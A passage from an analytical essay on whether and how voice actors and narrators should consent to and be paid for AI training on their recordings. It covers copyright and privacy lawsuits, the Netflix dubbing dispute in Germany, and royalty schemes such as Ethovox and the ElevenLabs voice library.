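Some developers pay actors, such as Jeffrey Armour, for training recordings. These payments may not help copyright owners, because Alsup and Chhabria agreed that an owner can't rely on lost training fees if the training is otherwise fair.

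The US Copyright Office took a different position in its report on generative AI training. The report, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, doesn't bind courts. The Office said lost licence fees can count as market harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It accepted market dilution as another kind of harm and rejected the comparison with human learning as a general excuse for copying. In its view, only some training will be fair use. Non-commercial research that doesn't reproduce the works has a strong case, while large-scale commercial training on pirated works to make competing material has a weak one. The Office recommended letting licensing markets develop before Congress considered intervening.

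Supporters of fair use can still point to two wins. Authors Alliance, a writers' organisation, calls Alsup's analysis "thoughtful and well-reasoned" in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). The US Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists the outcome as "Fair use found". But neither ruling binds other judges, and Chhabria stressed that his affected only thirteen authors who had "made the wrong arguments". Anthropic settled before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning.

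### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case, and Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval later that month. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each, before lawyers' fees. Authors and publishers divide the payment for each book.

This was payment for downloading pirated books, though news reports often described it as payment for AI training. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, and writers whose books Anthropic had only bought and scanned received nothing. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain its models. It got no licence for future training, and the authors kept the right to sue over anything the models produce.

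The $3,000 price reflects the risk of a trial. In a case of wilful infringement, US courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work without proof of what the owner lost. For 480,000 works, that comes to between $360 million and $72 billion. The price is therefore weak evidence of how much one book adds to a model. It is no evidence of what narration adds, because the case was about the text of books and narrators had no share.

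The settlement does show how much depends on the words "lawfully obtained". Anthropic could buy a used paperback and scan it, but audiobooks mostly come as downloads or streams, under terms that may forbid copying. YouTube's ban on crawling raises the same problem. In October 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by YouTube creators who allege that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, scraped videos to train video generators. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed some of YouTube's technical protections. A developer in that position could have a good fair use argument about training and still lose because of how it got the files.

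### The European exception

The European Union gives developers a default permission that copyright owners can withdraw. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving this use, which they can do online with a notice that software can read. They cannot opt out of mining by universities and similar bodies for scientific research. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. For owners who do nothing, at least, the default is close to the view that training needs no permission. A narrator who has transferred their rights will usually have to rely on the publisher to opt out. An opt-out made in 2026 does not apply to a copy that a developer lawfully made and trained on in 2023.

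### The reply from privacy law

Fair use is a defence only to copyright infringement. A developer that wins on all four factors may still have broken a law on the use of people's voices, and that law may protect a narrator who sold every copyright interest years ago.

The most important such law in the United States is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers voiceprints, fingerprints and face scans. Before a private company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. The company must also publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving that they lost money. Google paid about $100 million to settle claims under the act over a Google Photos feature that groups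 pictures by face.

In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued nine makers of voice models under the act. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the companies as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. The plaintiffs include Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks, and Yohance Lacour, who made a podcast that won a Pulitzer Prize.

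Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which the plaintiffs' law firm filed against Google on 11 May, alleges that Google trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech without telling the speakers. It points out that Google requires customers who want to clone a voice with one of its products to supply a recording in which the speaker agrees to the creation of a "synthetic voice model". The plaintiffs argue that Google therefore knew how to get permission and chose not to.

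That contrast is less damaging to Google than it looks, because Google could reply that only a clone uses one person's identity. The plaintiffs need to show that training a general model involves collecting voiceprints at all.

Google's published research describes software that converts speech into short numerical codes, which preserve details such as "speaker characteristics". Google then trains a model to predict sequences of these codes. The plaintiffs argue that this puts their voiceprints into the model's parameters, where Google cannot simply delete them on request. They want the court to order Google to destroy or retrain the models.

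The research supports the claim that information about voices passes through training, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover Dorcus's voiceprint from a finished model trained on a vast number of speakers. The plaintiffs also don't yet have direct proof that Google applied this process to the training data behind its commercial products. They allege it "on information and belief", which is normal at the start of a lawsuit, when the company still holds the records.

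The act applies to collection, so a court might not need to find a voiceprint in the finished model. If a developer computes a numerical profile of each speaker while preparing the data, for instance to sort clips by voice, that profile looks much more like a voiceprint than the model's parameters do. Computing it may break the law even if the developer later deletes it. The narrators seem to have a better chance with this argument than with one about what the parameters contain, but it depends on what each company did.

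In late July, Google and Meta asked federal judges to dismiss the suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Two 2026 rulings in other cases against Meta suggest which issues the two sides will argue over.

In one, an Illinois woman claimed that Meta had collected her voiceprint in breach of the act. A federal judge in California let her claim go ahead because it was still in dispute whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. That helps the narrators a little, because it means a company can't always end a case early by insisting that its recordings are just audio.

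In the other case, a federal judge in California dismissed a man's proposed class action alleging that Meta's messaging platforms secretly captured Facebook users' voiceprints. The judge found that he had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he opened his account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

The two outcomes are compatible because one depended on whether the recordings could identify the speaker and the other on whether the speaker had consented. But the dismissal is a setback for anyone who hopes privacy law will require fresh, specific permission. The court accepted consent given by clicking through account terms, which is about as broad and inattentive as consent gets. If other courts accept such terms as the written release that Illinois requires, companies with billions of account holders will face much less risk under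 the act than a start-up that buys its data.

Narrators can answer that Dorcus recorded her audiobooks for publishers. She may well have a Facebook account, but it would be a stretch to read Facebook's terms as permission to analyse recordings she never posted there.

Even a complete victory for the narrators would not establish that developers must pay for training. The Illinois act requires notice and a release, which a narrator could sign for nothing or for a single fee. But a victory would give narrators a release to sell, even if their publishers own the recordings. Developers would also have to specify a purpose and a period, which many buyouts omit.

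### Rulings on voices that sound like someone

Courts have been more willing to protect a voice when the complaint is about imitation. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court ruled in favour of Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor, after an anonymous TikTok account used an AI voice resembling his to narrate more than 180 videos. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, by Associated Press reporter Yamaguchi, describes the ruling as the first in Japan to recognise a right to one's own voice.

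The account's operator argued that the voice only sounded like Tsuda's. That argument might have defeated a copyright claim, but the court held that deliberately exploiting the commercial appeal of his voice infringed his publicity rights. It dismissed his demand to delete the videos because the account had already closed.

In California, the former NPR host David Greene is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a product that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Google filed a demurrer, arguing that the claims would fail even if everything Greene alleged were true. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a judge overruled it in October. The case can continue, but Greene hasn't yet had to prove that the voice is an imitation of his. US law was already fairly favorable to such claims, from Bette Midler's in 1988 to those of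 the two voice actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo*.

The Tokyo ruling was about what an audience heard, and a court could reach the same result whether the operator had trained on Tsuda's recordings or a good impressionist's. Greene also alleges that Google trained on his voice, according to Biometric Update, but the dispute began with how the NotebookLM host sounds. Musicians are trying to extend the argument. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports on a proposed class action in which Isbell and others accuse the music generator Suno of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify them.

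Most narrators whose recordings are in a large training set would struggle to bring a case like Tsuda's, because they would have to find a synthetic voice that listeners recognise as theirs. A foundation voice model may never produce one.

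## The view that each new use needs new consent

Many performers' unions and voice actors' associations think a narrator's agreement to read a crime novel should cover only the audiobook. Under this view, the publisher would need new consent from the narrator to train a model on the recording, and the model's owner would need new consent to sell a synthetic version of the narrator to a game studio. Some US states have written part of this idea into laws on digital replica clauses.

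One argument for this view is that people can only consent to something they understand. By this argument, Greg Marston, who expected his recordings only to be played back, never agreed to IBM's "Connor", whatever his contract allowed. The understanding can be partial. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing much anatomy, as long as they know its purpose and main risks. Similarly, a speaker can consent without knowing what a parameter is, as long as they know that the recording will train a model, whether the model can imitate them and who will be able to use it.

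The other argument is that a voice is part of a person. Unlike someone who sells a house and moves out, a narrator keeps using the same voice, at the next job and perhaps to phone the bank. If a clone advertises something unpleasant, listeners may blame the narrator. The Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), a German voice actors' association, says its members are "creators of art, not sources of data", according to the online retailer Galaxus. This argument is strongest for voice clones. It is weaker for a foundation voice model, because people who listen to the model don't hear the narrator.

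### Credit or control

Campaigners often summarise what creative workers are owed as "consent, credit, compensation", meaning that a developer should ask first, name the people whose work it used, and pay them. NAVA's version for voice actors is "consent, control, compensation".

Credit is worth less to a voice actor than to an illustrator or a novelist. Voice actors interviewed for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, 2025) said that audiobook publishers often name the narrator but commercial and corporate clients rarely do. Credit also gives actors no control over how their recordings are used later. Linda Johnson, for example, can't use her credit on LJ Speech to stop anyone from cloning her voice. Some actors would presumably prefer not to be named on a clone at all.

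Under NAVA's pledge for companies that handle voice actors' recordings, a performer should have "reasonable control" over the types of work a synthetic voice can produce, within limits the two sides agree on in advance. This is a little weaker than requiring new consent for every use, since an actor could approve a whole category at the start. One signatory, the Mexican studio Maikolofoni, goes further in its own policy, requiring new, explicit consent for any purpose outside the original agreement and promising performers a procedure for revoking consent.

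The pledge is easy for some of its other signatories to keep. LA Casting and Leonardo Audio, for example, say they don't make or train synthetic voices. The pledge also doesn't bind companies that don't sign it, a problem for any voluntary code, including the Human Consent Standard of May 2026.

### What twenty voice actors described

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 20 professional voice actors living in the United States, who had 4 to 20 years' experience. Each interview lasted 40 to 70 minutes. The researchers asked how an ordinary job runs from start to finish and looked for risks at each stage.

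The first stage is finding work. Some casting platforms let clients stay anonymous, so an actor can't easily tell a real job from an attempt to collect voices. An agent can check, but very few of the participants had one or knew their clients directly.

Actors send audition recordings before they have a contract for the job. Clients often require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement and promise nothing in return. The paper cites five participants for reports that actors heard their auditions in released work without having been hired. Some actors insert beeps to make a sample unusable, but most of those interviewed thought this might lose them the job. They watch instead for warning signs, such as a request for an unusually long sample.

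Contracts caused problems even for careful actors. In one case, a publisher signed an exhibit with a clause allowing it to replicate the narrator's voice, but the narrator never saw the exhibit. In another, a video game contract had a "No-AI" clause, but the developers hadn't seen it and synthesised the actor's voice.

One participant was the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. He received a fee for one session and a yearly fee for not working for competitors, and his contract covered any technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting his voice to other firms. His voice appeared in explainer videos, commercials and a video game, and he received no additional pay. He told the interviewers that he had since negotiated a higher rate, although the paper's list of incidents records the renegotiation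 as failed.

After actors deliver a recording, they mostly can't see how it is used. One said there was no way to check whether a client was keeping to the agreed uses "unless I catch it in the wild". Others worried that clients could now use AI for pick-ups, the small corrections for which they would normally hire the actor again.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that consent, credit and compensation leave too much out, so their framework, PRAC3, adds privacy, reputation and accountability. They add privacy because a voice can identify its owner. Reputation covers cases such as an actor whose game character appeared in pornographic scenes a player made with AI. Accountability is a problem because a recording may pass through so many agents, platforms and studios that the actor can't tell which of them misused it.

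The paper also argues that these risks are "long-tailed", meaning that a recording can enter new products and models years after the speaker agreed to anything. The voice assistant case fits this well. But showing how long this reuse lasts would require counting the uses of a set of recordings in its first, fifth and tenth years, which interviews can't do. The paper says that contributing to LibriSpeech has exposed people to risks a decade later. That is plausible, but the paper lists no incident in which a harm was traced to that dataset.

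Twenty interviews are enough to find many of the problems. If a problem affects one actor in ten, a random sample of 20 will include at least one affected person about 88% of the time. Twenty interviews are much less useful for estimating how common a problem is. Five actors out of 20 is 25%, but with a random sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

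This sample wasn't random either, because actors who accept an invitation to discuss AI risks may have had more trouble than most. The study lists 16 incidents, but several seem to be duplicates, and the ones about scam calls are fears rather than things that happened to the participants. The study is good evidence that consent can fail at every stage of a job, but it isn't a reliable guide to how often that happens.

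### The older debate about stored tissue

Medical researchers faced a similar problem long before speech models, because a stored blood sample can outlast the study it was meant for. From 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The written consent form covered more than diabetes, much as Gayanne Potter's contract apparently covered more than she thought. In 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

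Ethicists distinguish three ways of asking for consent to this kind of reuse.

| Type of consent | What the person agrees to | When someone has to ask again | A version for voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | One named study | For every new study | "You may use this recording to train version 1 of this speech recogniser" |
| Broad | A range of future research, under stated rules | When a study falls outside the range | "You may use it to train speech recognisers" |
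| Dynamic | Choices that the person can change online | When a new use falls outside those choices | "You may use it for screen readers; ask me about advertising" |

The case for specific consent is that people care what their samples or recordings are used for. Many of the Havasupai would have given blood for diabetes research but refused it for research on migration. Similarly, an actor who is glad to voice a screen reader might refuse to voice a political advert.

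Broad consent makes large, long-lived collections possible. UK Biobank recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and asked them to support health research in general. In 2006, nobody could have listed all the later studies, and contacting everyone before each one would have been slow and expensive. Defenders of broad consent argue that a person can understand and accept a general purpose without knowing the details.

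UK Biobank is a weak precedent for the perpetual buyout. Its volunteers also give broad consent, but UK Biobank limits research to health and the public interest, checks researchers' applications, and lets volunteers withdraw. A perpetual licence "for any purpose" has none of these safeguards.

Dynamic consent is meant to keep the benefits of both. Participants have an online account where they can see what researchers are doing and change their choices. The usual objection is that people get tired of being asked. A developer that asks 10,000 speakers about 20 new uses a year sends 200,000 requests. Many speakers will stop reading them, as most people have with cookie notices, and their consent will then be hardly better than a signature on a buyout.

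Supporters can reply that the developer should ask for consent to categories of use and send a new request only when a use falls outside them. An agent or a union could also answer for people who would rather not handle requests themselves. Both would reduce the number of requests people have to answer, but they move back towards broad consent. The category "customer service", for example, could include both a railway's timetable line and a debt collector.

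Another objection is that one refusal could block a whole dataset. Suppose a developer needs permission from 1,000 speakers, and each is 99% likely to agree. The chance that all agree is about 1 in 23,000. A rule requiring everyone's agreement would therefore stop almost every new use.

The consent view doesn't require everyone to agree, because the developer can leave out the people who refuse and train on the rest. The LibriTTS team discarded about 40% of its audio for technical reasons and still produced one of the most widely used datasets in speech research, so losing another 1% to refusals would hardly matter.

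The objection is more serious in three situations. If a model has already been trained, the developer can't easily remove one speaker's contribution. If a language has only a few recorded speakers, two or three refusals could ruin the dataset. And if the recordings are old, many speakers will never answer a request for new consent. Somebody who read a chapter for LibriVox in 2006 may have changed their email address or died. If silence counts as refusal, a developer could lose most of an old dataset even though hardly anyone objected.

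Health researchers can sometimes ask an ethics committee to waive consent when contacting people is impractical and the risk is low. Commercial voice developers have no equivalent process, and it isn't obvious that they should, because selling a product is a weaker reason to waive consent than medical research.

### Approval for each advert

The clearest working example of new consent for each use is a 2024 agreement between SAG-AFTRA and Narrativ, an online platform where performers license clones of their voices for digital audio adverts. A brand must name the product and send a draft of the advert to the performer, who can accept or decline. Performers set their own prices, at or above union minimums, and can rule out categories of advert in advance. If a performer leaves, Narrativ must delete the clone and the recordings used to make it.

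This arrangement deals quite well with the usual objections. If a speaker refuses, the brand loses one voice for one advert, and there are others on the platform. Fatigue is less of a problem because each request comes with an offer of money. But the arrangement depends on each advert having one speaker, one client and one script. Thousands of recordings contribute to every sentence a foundation voice model produces, and no company could send each sentence to thousands of people for approval.

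The union's agreement with Replica Studios, which covered digital voices for video games, was looser. According to SAG-AFTRA, performers had to consent to uses of their digital voice and could opt out of its continued use "in new works". This limit is practical because a studio can finish and sell a game without worrying that an actor will withdraw halfway through, and the actor can still refuse to let the voice be used in a sequel.

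The union said that affected members of the voice-over community had approved the deal, but PC Gamer reported that many industry veterans felt nobody had listened to them. This was awkward for an agreement based on consent. Individual performers could still decide whether to license their own voices, but those who objected would have to compete with voices licensed under the deal anyway.

Replica closed its service on 30 June 2025, less than 18 months after the announcement. The closure may be only weak evidence that companies can't afford to ask and pay performers. Doing so probably costs more than scraping recordings, but MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* also describes an overcrowded market, and start-ups often close for reasons unrelated to consent.

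### German dubbing actors and Netflix

Narrativ and Replica both wanted a deal with performers. In Germany, dubbing actors tried to get similar protection from a much larger customer that already had its own terms.

Netflix had asked German voice actors to sign an Assignment of Rights Agreement giving it whatever consents it needed to work with "powerful AI systems", improve them and continue using them. The rights would last at least 50 years, with no further payment, according to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*. The actress Vivien Faber wrote on Threads that colleagues had been refusing Netflix work since the beginning of January 2026, as heise online's *Dispute over AI clause* reported. By early February, Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) was calling the refusals a grassroots boycott.

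Netflix called the dispute a misunderstanding of its technical intentions. It also warned that if the actors didn't return, it would release its titles in Germany with subtitles only, according to Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing*.

The VDS commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Spirit Legal, which advised actors not to sign. The firm argued that the training clause did not define a type of use. It also argued that a general clause undermined the agreement's separate consent requirements for voice clones, and that actors could only accept or reject the whole package.

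The actors' union BFFS, which has more than 4,300 members to the VDS's fewer than 700, took the other side. It had negotiated AI terms with Netflix in the summer of 2025. heise online's *Netflix Dubbing* reports that those terms require an actor's explicit, separate consent before Netflix can use their work for an AI voice, even one that doesn't sound like them. Most replica agreements cover only voices that listeners could recognise. BFFS warned that actors who refused to sign would lose roles and fees, and commissioned its own opinion from the copyright scholar Artur-Axel Wandtke, who wrote that Spirit Legal's central conclusions rested on "incorrect legal premises".

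Each opinion supported the side that paid for it, and German courts have not yet ruled on AI clauses in dubbing contracts. But the two groups are partly arguing about different things. BFFS stresses that an actor can refuse an AI voice, which audiences hear. The VDS objects to training, which happens earlier and which the actor agrees to along with the job. An actor could refuse every AI voice Netflix proposed and still have helped improve the company's systems.

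The dispute also shows how hard it is to refuse. Peter Flechtner no longer dubs Hopper in the animated *Stranger Things: Tales from '85*, Galaxus reports. *Ärger mit Netflix* (tv-media.at) reports that Natascha Geisler was the German voice of Jennifer Lopez until Geisler refused to sign an AI clause. *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reports that in November Netflix replaced the German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* because of the dispute. An actor who signs after seeing this happen to colleagues has consented, but the signature is weak evidence that they are happy with training.

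The VDS wants actors to be able to refuse training without any professional disadvantage. Netflix doesn't need to train AI on an actor to dub a series, so it could offer the two separately, with two signatures and two prices. That makes training different from most contract terms, which a buyer could fairly defend by saying that every job comes with terms and that needing the money doesn't make a contract invalid. Similarly, under EU data protection law, consent may not count as freely given if a company makes a contract depend on data processing that the contract doesn't require.

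Separate signatures would help, but they would be hard to enforce. A studio doesn't have to explain why it cast someone else, and an actor who refused training and then stopped getting calls would struggle to prove that the refusal was the reason. This is a good argument for collective agreements, under which the actor doesn't have to refuse alone, and BFFS could fairly say it already has one.

The actors have not yet succeeded in getting the clause removed. Hesse (2026) reports in *Netflix unter Druck* that in September the VDS asked Germany's competition authority to examine whether Netflix was abusing its market position, and backed several speakers' complaints to Berlin's data protection regulator. Crofts (2026) reports in *Netflix faces German complaints over AI voice training* that Netflix said the complaint "lacked merit".

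In November Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, announced that he would sue Netflix. He says Netflix's reply to his request for his personal data shows that the company had already trained AI on his recordings without asking or paying him. Netflix told the news agency dpa that its use of AI is lawful and pointed to the BFFS agreement, according to medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026). If Klemm is right about the earlier training, a clause that Netflix introduced later may not cover it.

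Also in November, Netflix and BFFS agreed on better pay from January 2027. The yearly pot for follow-up payments, shared by dubbing actors in the 15 most successful series and 15 most successful films, will rise from €475,000 to €750,000 (Schock, 2026, *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt*). The AI clause is unchanged. The extra money depends on a title's popularity, so an actor whose recordings are useful for training but whose series does poorly will get none of it.

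### Children's voices

Consent is harder still when the performer is a child. In June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association, a British group, published an open letter about a studio that would not remove an AI clause from its contracts for a long-running animated series. More than 900 people signed it, according to *UK Agents Condemn AI Clauses in Contracts for Child Voice Actors* (Knapp, 2026). In the letter, the association argues that a child's voice shouldn't become a "permanent commercial asset" before the child can decide.

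A studio might want such a clause because children's voices change. A long-running cartoon has to recast its young characters every few years, and a voice clone would let a character sound the same for decades. But the studio could then keep using the clone to voice a six-year-old long after the actor had grown up, and might not hire another child for the part.

Parents normally sign for their children. They can judge whether an afternoon in a recording studio is a good idea much more easily than they can predict what their child will think at 30 about a synthetic voice. Some long-running health studies ask participants who joined as children to consent again when they reach adulthood. A studio could do the same, and treat the parents' permission as expired if the actor said no or didn't answer. By then, though, a model trained on a six-year-old's voice might have been in use for twelve years.

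## The view that payment should last as long as the model earns

A narrator could agree to training once, give up any say over later products, and be paid every year the model makes money. Some performers' unions and a few AI companies have agreed to roughly this arrangement. It saves the developer from asking 10,000 speakers for new consent, and the narrator from having to guess in 2026 what a recording will be worth in 2036. The developer owes little if the model sells poorly, but must keep paying the narrator for twenty years if it sells that long.

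Entertainment already has payments like this. Songwriters collect royalties, and many screen actors collect residuals, which are further payments for each reuse, or each period of reuse, of a finished work. American film actors went on strike in 1960 to get residuals for films sold to television. The studios agreed to pay residuals on films made from then on, and for older films they paid a lump sum of $2.25 million towards a pension and health plan.

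A common argument for residuals is that a rerun fills airtime that could have gone to new work, so actors compete with their own old performances. A speech model competes with narrators more directly, because it can read new books as well as old ones.

Many people who help make something lasting get only a wage, which is the obvious objection to this view. A bricklayer, for example, doesn't share in a building's rent. Session musicians have mostly worked for a flat fee, and a narrator who is one of 10,000 in a dataset looks more like a session musician than a songwriter. But lawmakers have sometimes changed the terms for session musicians. Under a 2011 EU directive, record producers must set aside 20% of certain revenue from recordings more than 50 years old for performers who originally took a single payment, and the performers can't sign this right away. Which workers get royalties rather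 than just a wage has changed before, often after a strike, so the comparison with bricklayers doesn't settle how narrators should be paid.

### The Ethovox agreement

The most detailed attempt to apply this view to a foundation voice model is an October 2024 agreement between SAG-AFTRA and Ethovox, a company founded by the video game voice actor Cissy Jones. Ethovox planned a base model that it or its customers could use to build voice clones of particular people. SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* sets out what contributors to the base model get.

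Performers first get a session fee of at least $563 for the first hour and $148 for each further half hour. A five-hour session therefore costs at least $1,747 ($563 plus eight times $148). Ethovox also pays another 18.75% into the union's health and retirement plans. In exchange, it may use the recordings to create the base model while the agreement is in force.

The contributors then share at least 3.6% of the gross revenue from licensing, selling or using the model, in proportion to the hours of audio each has in it. Ethovox has to pay this every quarter, with the same 18.75% on top. Because the percentage applies to gross revenue, Ethovox would owe the money even in a year when it made a loss. A developer could much more easily shrink a share of profit, by adding costs. If a customer pays with something other than money, such as its own stock, Ethovox has to estimate the value of what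 it received and pay the usual percentage.

But the percentage applies to what Ethovox earns, not to what its customers earn. If a game studio paid $100,000 for a licence and the game made $50 million, all the contributors together would get $3,600.

Under the agreement, consent lasts for as long as Ethovox uses the model, and contributors have no procedure for withdrawing it. This is the agreement's furthest departure from the idea that each new use needs new consent. Ethovox must still bargain with the union before using the recordings for anything else, such as cloning a contributor's voice.

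If Ethovox sells or transfers its rights in the model, the contributors' consent lapses until the buyer signs up to the same duties, including the revenue share, and SAG-AFTRA accepts the buyer's signature "in its complete and sole discretion". One gap in ordinary training contracts was the sale of a company, and this term closes it fairly well. But the decision belongs to the union, so an actor who distrusts the buyer has no individual veto.

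The terms for old recordings are similar. Ethovox can use them only with written consent from the performer, or from the estate if the performer has died, and must pay at least a one-hour session fee plus the revenue share. This applies wherever the recordings came from, so an audiobook publisher that owned the audio outright could not sign on the narrator's behalf, although this happens in many other deals.

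The union can also check the payments. Ethovox must supply a list of contributors with their percentages and a quarterly report of its revenue, and must open its unredacted books within 90 days of a request. Late payments incur a 5% penalty and can eventually double. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Ethovox will also tell performers what kind of use each licensee makes of the model. A lone narrator with a revenue clause in a private contract would struggle to get any of these terms, or to afford an accountant who could interpret the records.

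Two union committees approved the deal. Some members opposed it, as they had opposed the union's earlier AI agreements, because they saw any use of AI as a threat to their livelihoods. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, answered that voice actors need "more contractual protection, not less", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox*. He argues that AI companies will get voices anyway, and that without agreements like this one the terms will be worse for actors.

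The agreement was due to expire on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it. Neither SAG-AFTRA nor Ethovox seems to have announced an extension, and neither has published a figure for the model's revenue or for payments to contributors. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has received money from the 3.6%.

Ethovox would probably still have to pay after the agreement expires. The revenue clause requires payment for "the entire duration of time" that Ethovox uses the model. The expiry clause doesn't list the revenue share among the terms that survive, but its list is open-ended. Ethovox had the right to create a model from the recordings only during the agreement's term, so it would apparently need a new agreement to train a second model on them after that.

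The wording is less clear about a successor model trained on synthetic speech from the first. Generating that speech is arguably a "use" of the first model, but if Ethovox sold only the successor, the two sides could disagree about how much of the revenue counted.

### What 3.6% comes to

If a model built on these terms earned $10 million a year, which would be a good result for a start-up, and contained 1,000 hours of audio, the contributors would share $360,000 a year, or $360 per hour of audio. Somebody with five hours in the model would get $1,800 a year, slightly more than the $1,747 session fee. After ten years, they would have received $18,000 on top of that fee.

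The sum falls quickly as the dataset grows. The last two rows below use the approximate size of Raon-OpenTTS's training set and an estimate for Qwen3-TTS's. Neither model is connected to Ethovox.

| Hours of audio in the model | Yearly payment per hour | Yearly payment for 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $360 | $1,800 |
| 10,000 | $36 | $180 |
| 615,000 | $0.59 | $2.93 |
| 5 million | $0.07 | $0.36 |

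This dilution happens because the contributors' pool is a fixed percentage of revenue. Each new recording takes its share from the people already in the model and doesn't increase the percentage the developer pays. If the dataset grows tenfold, revenue also has to grow tenfold, to $100 million, for the five-hour contributor to keep earning $1,800. That could happen if the extra data made the model much better. But a developer would willingly add 9,000 hours to raise revenue by half, and the early contributors would then lose 85% of their income from the model.

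Session fees limit this somewhat. At the five-hour rate, 10,000 hours of new recordings would cost about $3.5 million before plan contributions. Old recordings could be far cheaper, because the minimum is one hour's fee however much audio the performer supplies. If 200 narrators each supplied 50 hours of old audiobooks at the minimum, Ethovox would get 10,000 hours for $112,600. The narrators might demand more, and they would be entitled to most of the revenue share afterwards.

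Guaranteeing $360 an hour wouldn't work either. That would take 36% of the assumed revenue with 10,000 hours, and about 22 times the revenue with 615,000 hours. A union could instead ask for something the Ethovox agreement lacks, either a percentage that rises with the size of the dataset or a limit on how many hours can be added without the existing contributors' agreement.

The example also assumes that every hour in the studio yields an hour of usable audio. Rest breaks, mistakes and retakes reduce the usable amount, and the contributor receives a share of revenue only for the audio that ends up in the model. Hours are a crude measure of a person's contribution, but both sides can count them.

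### Paying when somebody uses a voice

Other companies tie contributors' payments to different events. These include ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech; Shutterstock and Adobe, which sell stock images and license them or train models on them; and Synthesia, which makes videos with synthetic presenters called avatars.

| Scheme | What triggers a payment | What decides each person's share |
|---|---|---|
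| Ethovox | Revenue from the base model | Hours of audio in the model |
| ElevenLabs Voice Library | A paying customer generates speech with the clone | Amount of speech, customer's plan, notice period |
| Shutterstock Contributor Fund | A customer licenses a dataset | Amount of the contributor's content in it |
| Adobe Firefly bonus | Adobe chooses to pay one | Eligible content and its ordinary sales |
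| Synthesia share pool | The company grants shares | The company, which favours popular avatars |

The ElevenLabs scheme has the clearest link between use and payment. People clone their own voices, put them in the library, and earn money when other customers generate speech with them. A new voice doesn't dilute the others' shares of a fixed pool, as it would under Ethovox, though it may take some of their customers.

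ElevenLabs (2026) reported that voice creators had earned over $22 million by about May 2026, double the total of six months earlier, and contrasted this with the usual one-time fee. More than 10,400 people were earning, which averages about $2,100 each since the scheme began, though the distribution is surely very uneven. One creator in the company's post makes a full-time living from a voice called Christopher. The actor Jessica Anne Bogart has earned more from the company's voice library than from her previous five years of acting. The company picked these examples and didn't give a median.

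The rate for each use is low. In a company post, ElevenLabs has put the default at around $0.03 per 1,000 characters. A 70,000-word novel has roughly 400,000 characters, so it would earn the voice's owner about $12. The same post describes a publisher who couldn't afford to make audiobooks at more than $3,000 a title. That sum covers more than the narrator, but the owner would earn $3,000 only after the voice had been used for about 250 novels at the default rate. However, the voice could read all 250 in a weekend without any work from its owner.

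ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) sets several limits on payment that matter as much as the rate. Creators earn nothing when customers on a free plan use their voice. In ElevenAgents, the company's product for automated conversations, they earn at most $0.01 a minute, so a voice that talked nonstop on one telephone line for a year would earn at most $5,256. ElevenLabs can also suspend a creator's payments at its discretion. Kits AI's *Monitoring your earnings* lists a payment of $0.20 a minute, roughly seven times the ElevenLabs default for the same length of speech, but only for audio that users download.

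A creator can remove a voice from the library at any time, but customers who have already added it can keep using it until a notice period ends. ElevenLabs' *Payouts* explains that the creator chooses this period at the start, from zero to two years. A longer period can bring a higher rate. Once the voice is in the library, the creator can lengthen the period but not shorten it. Customers can keep using audio they generated before the period ended.

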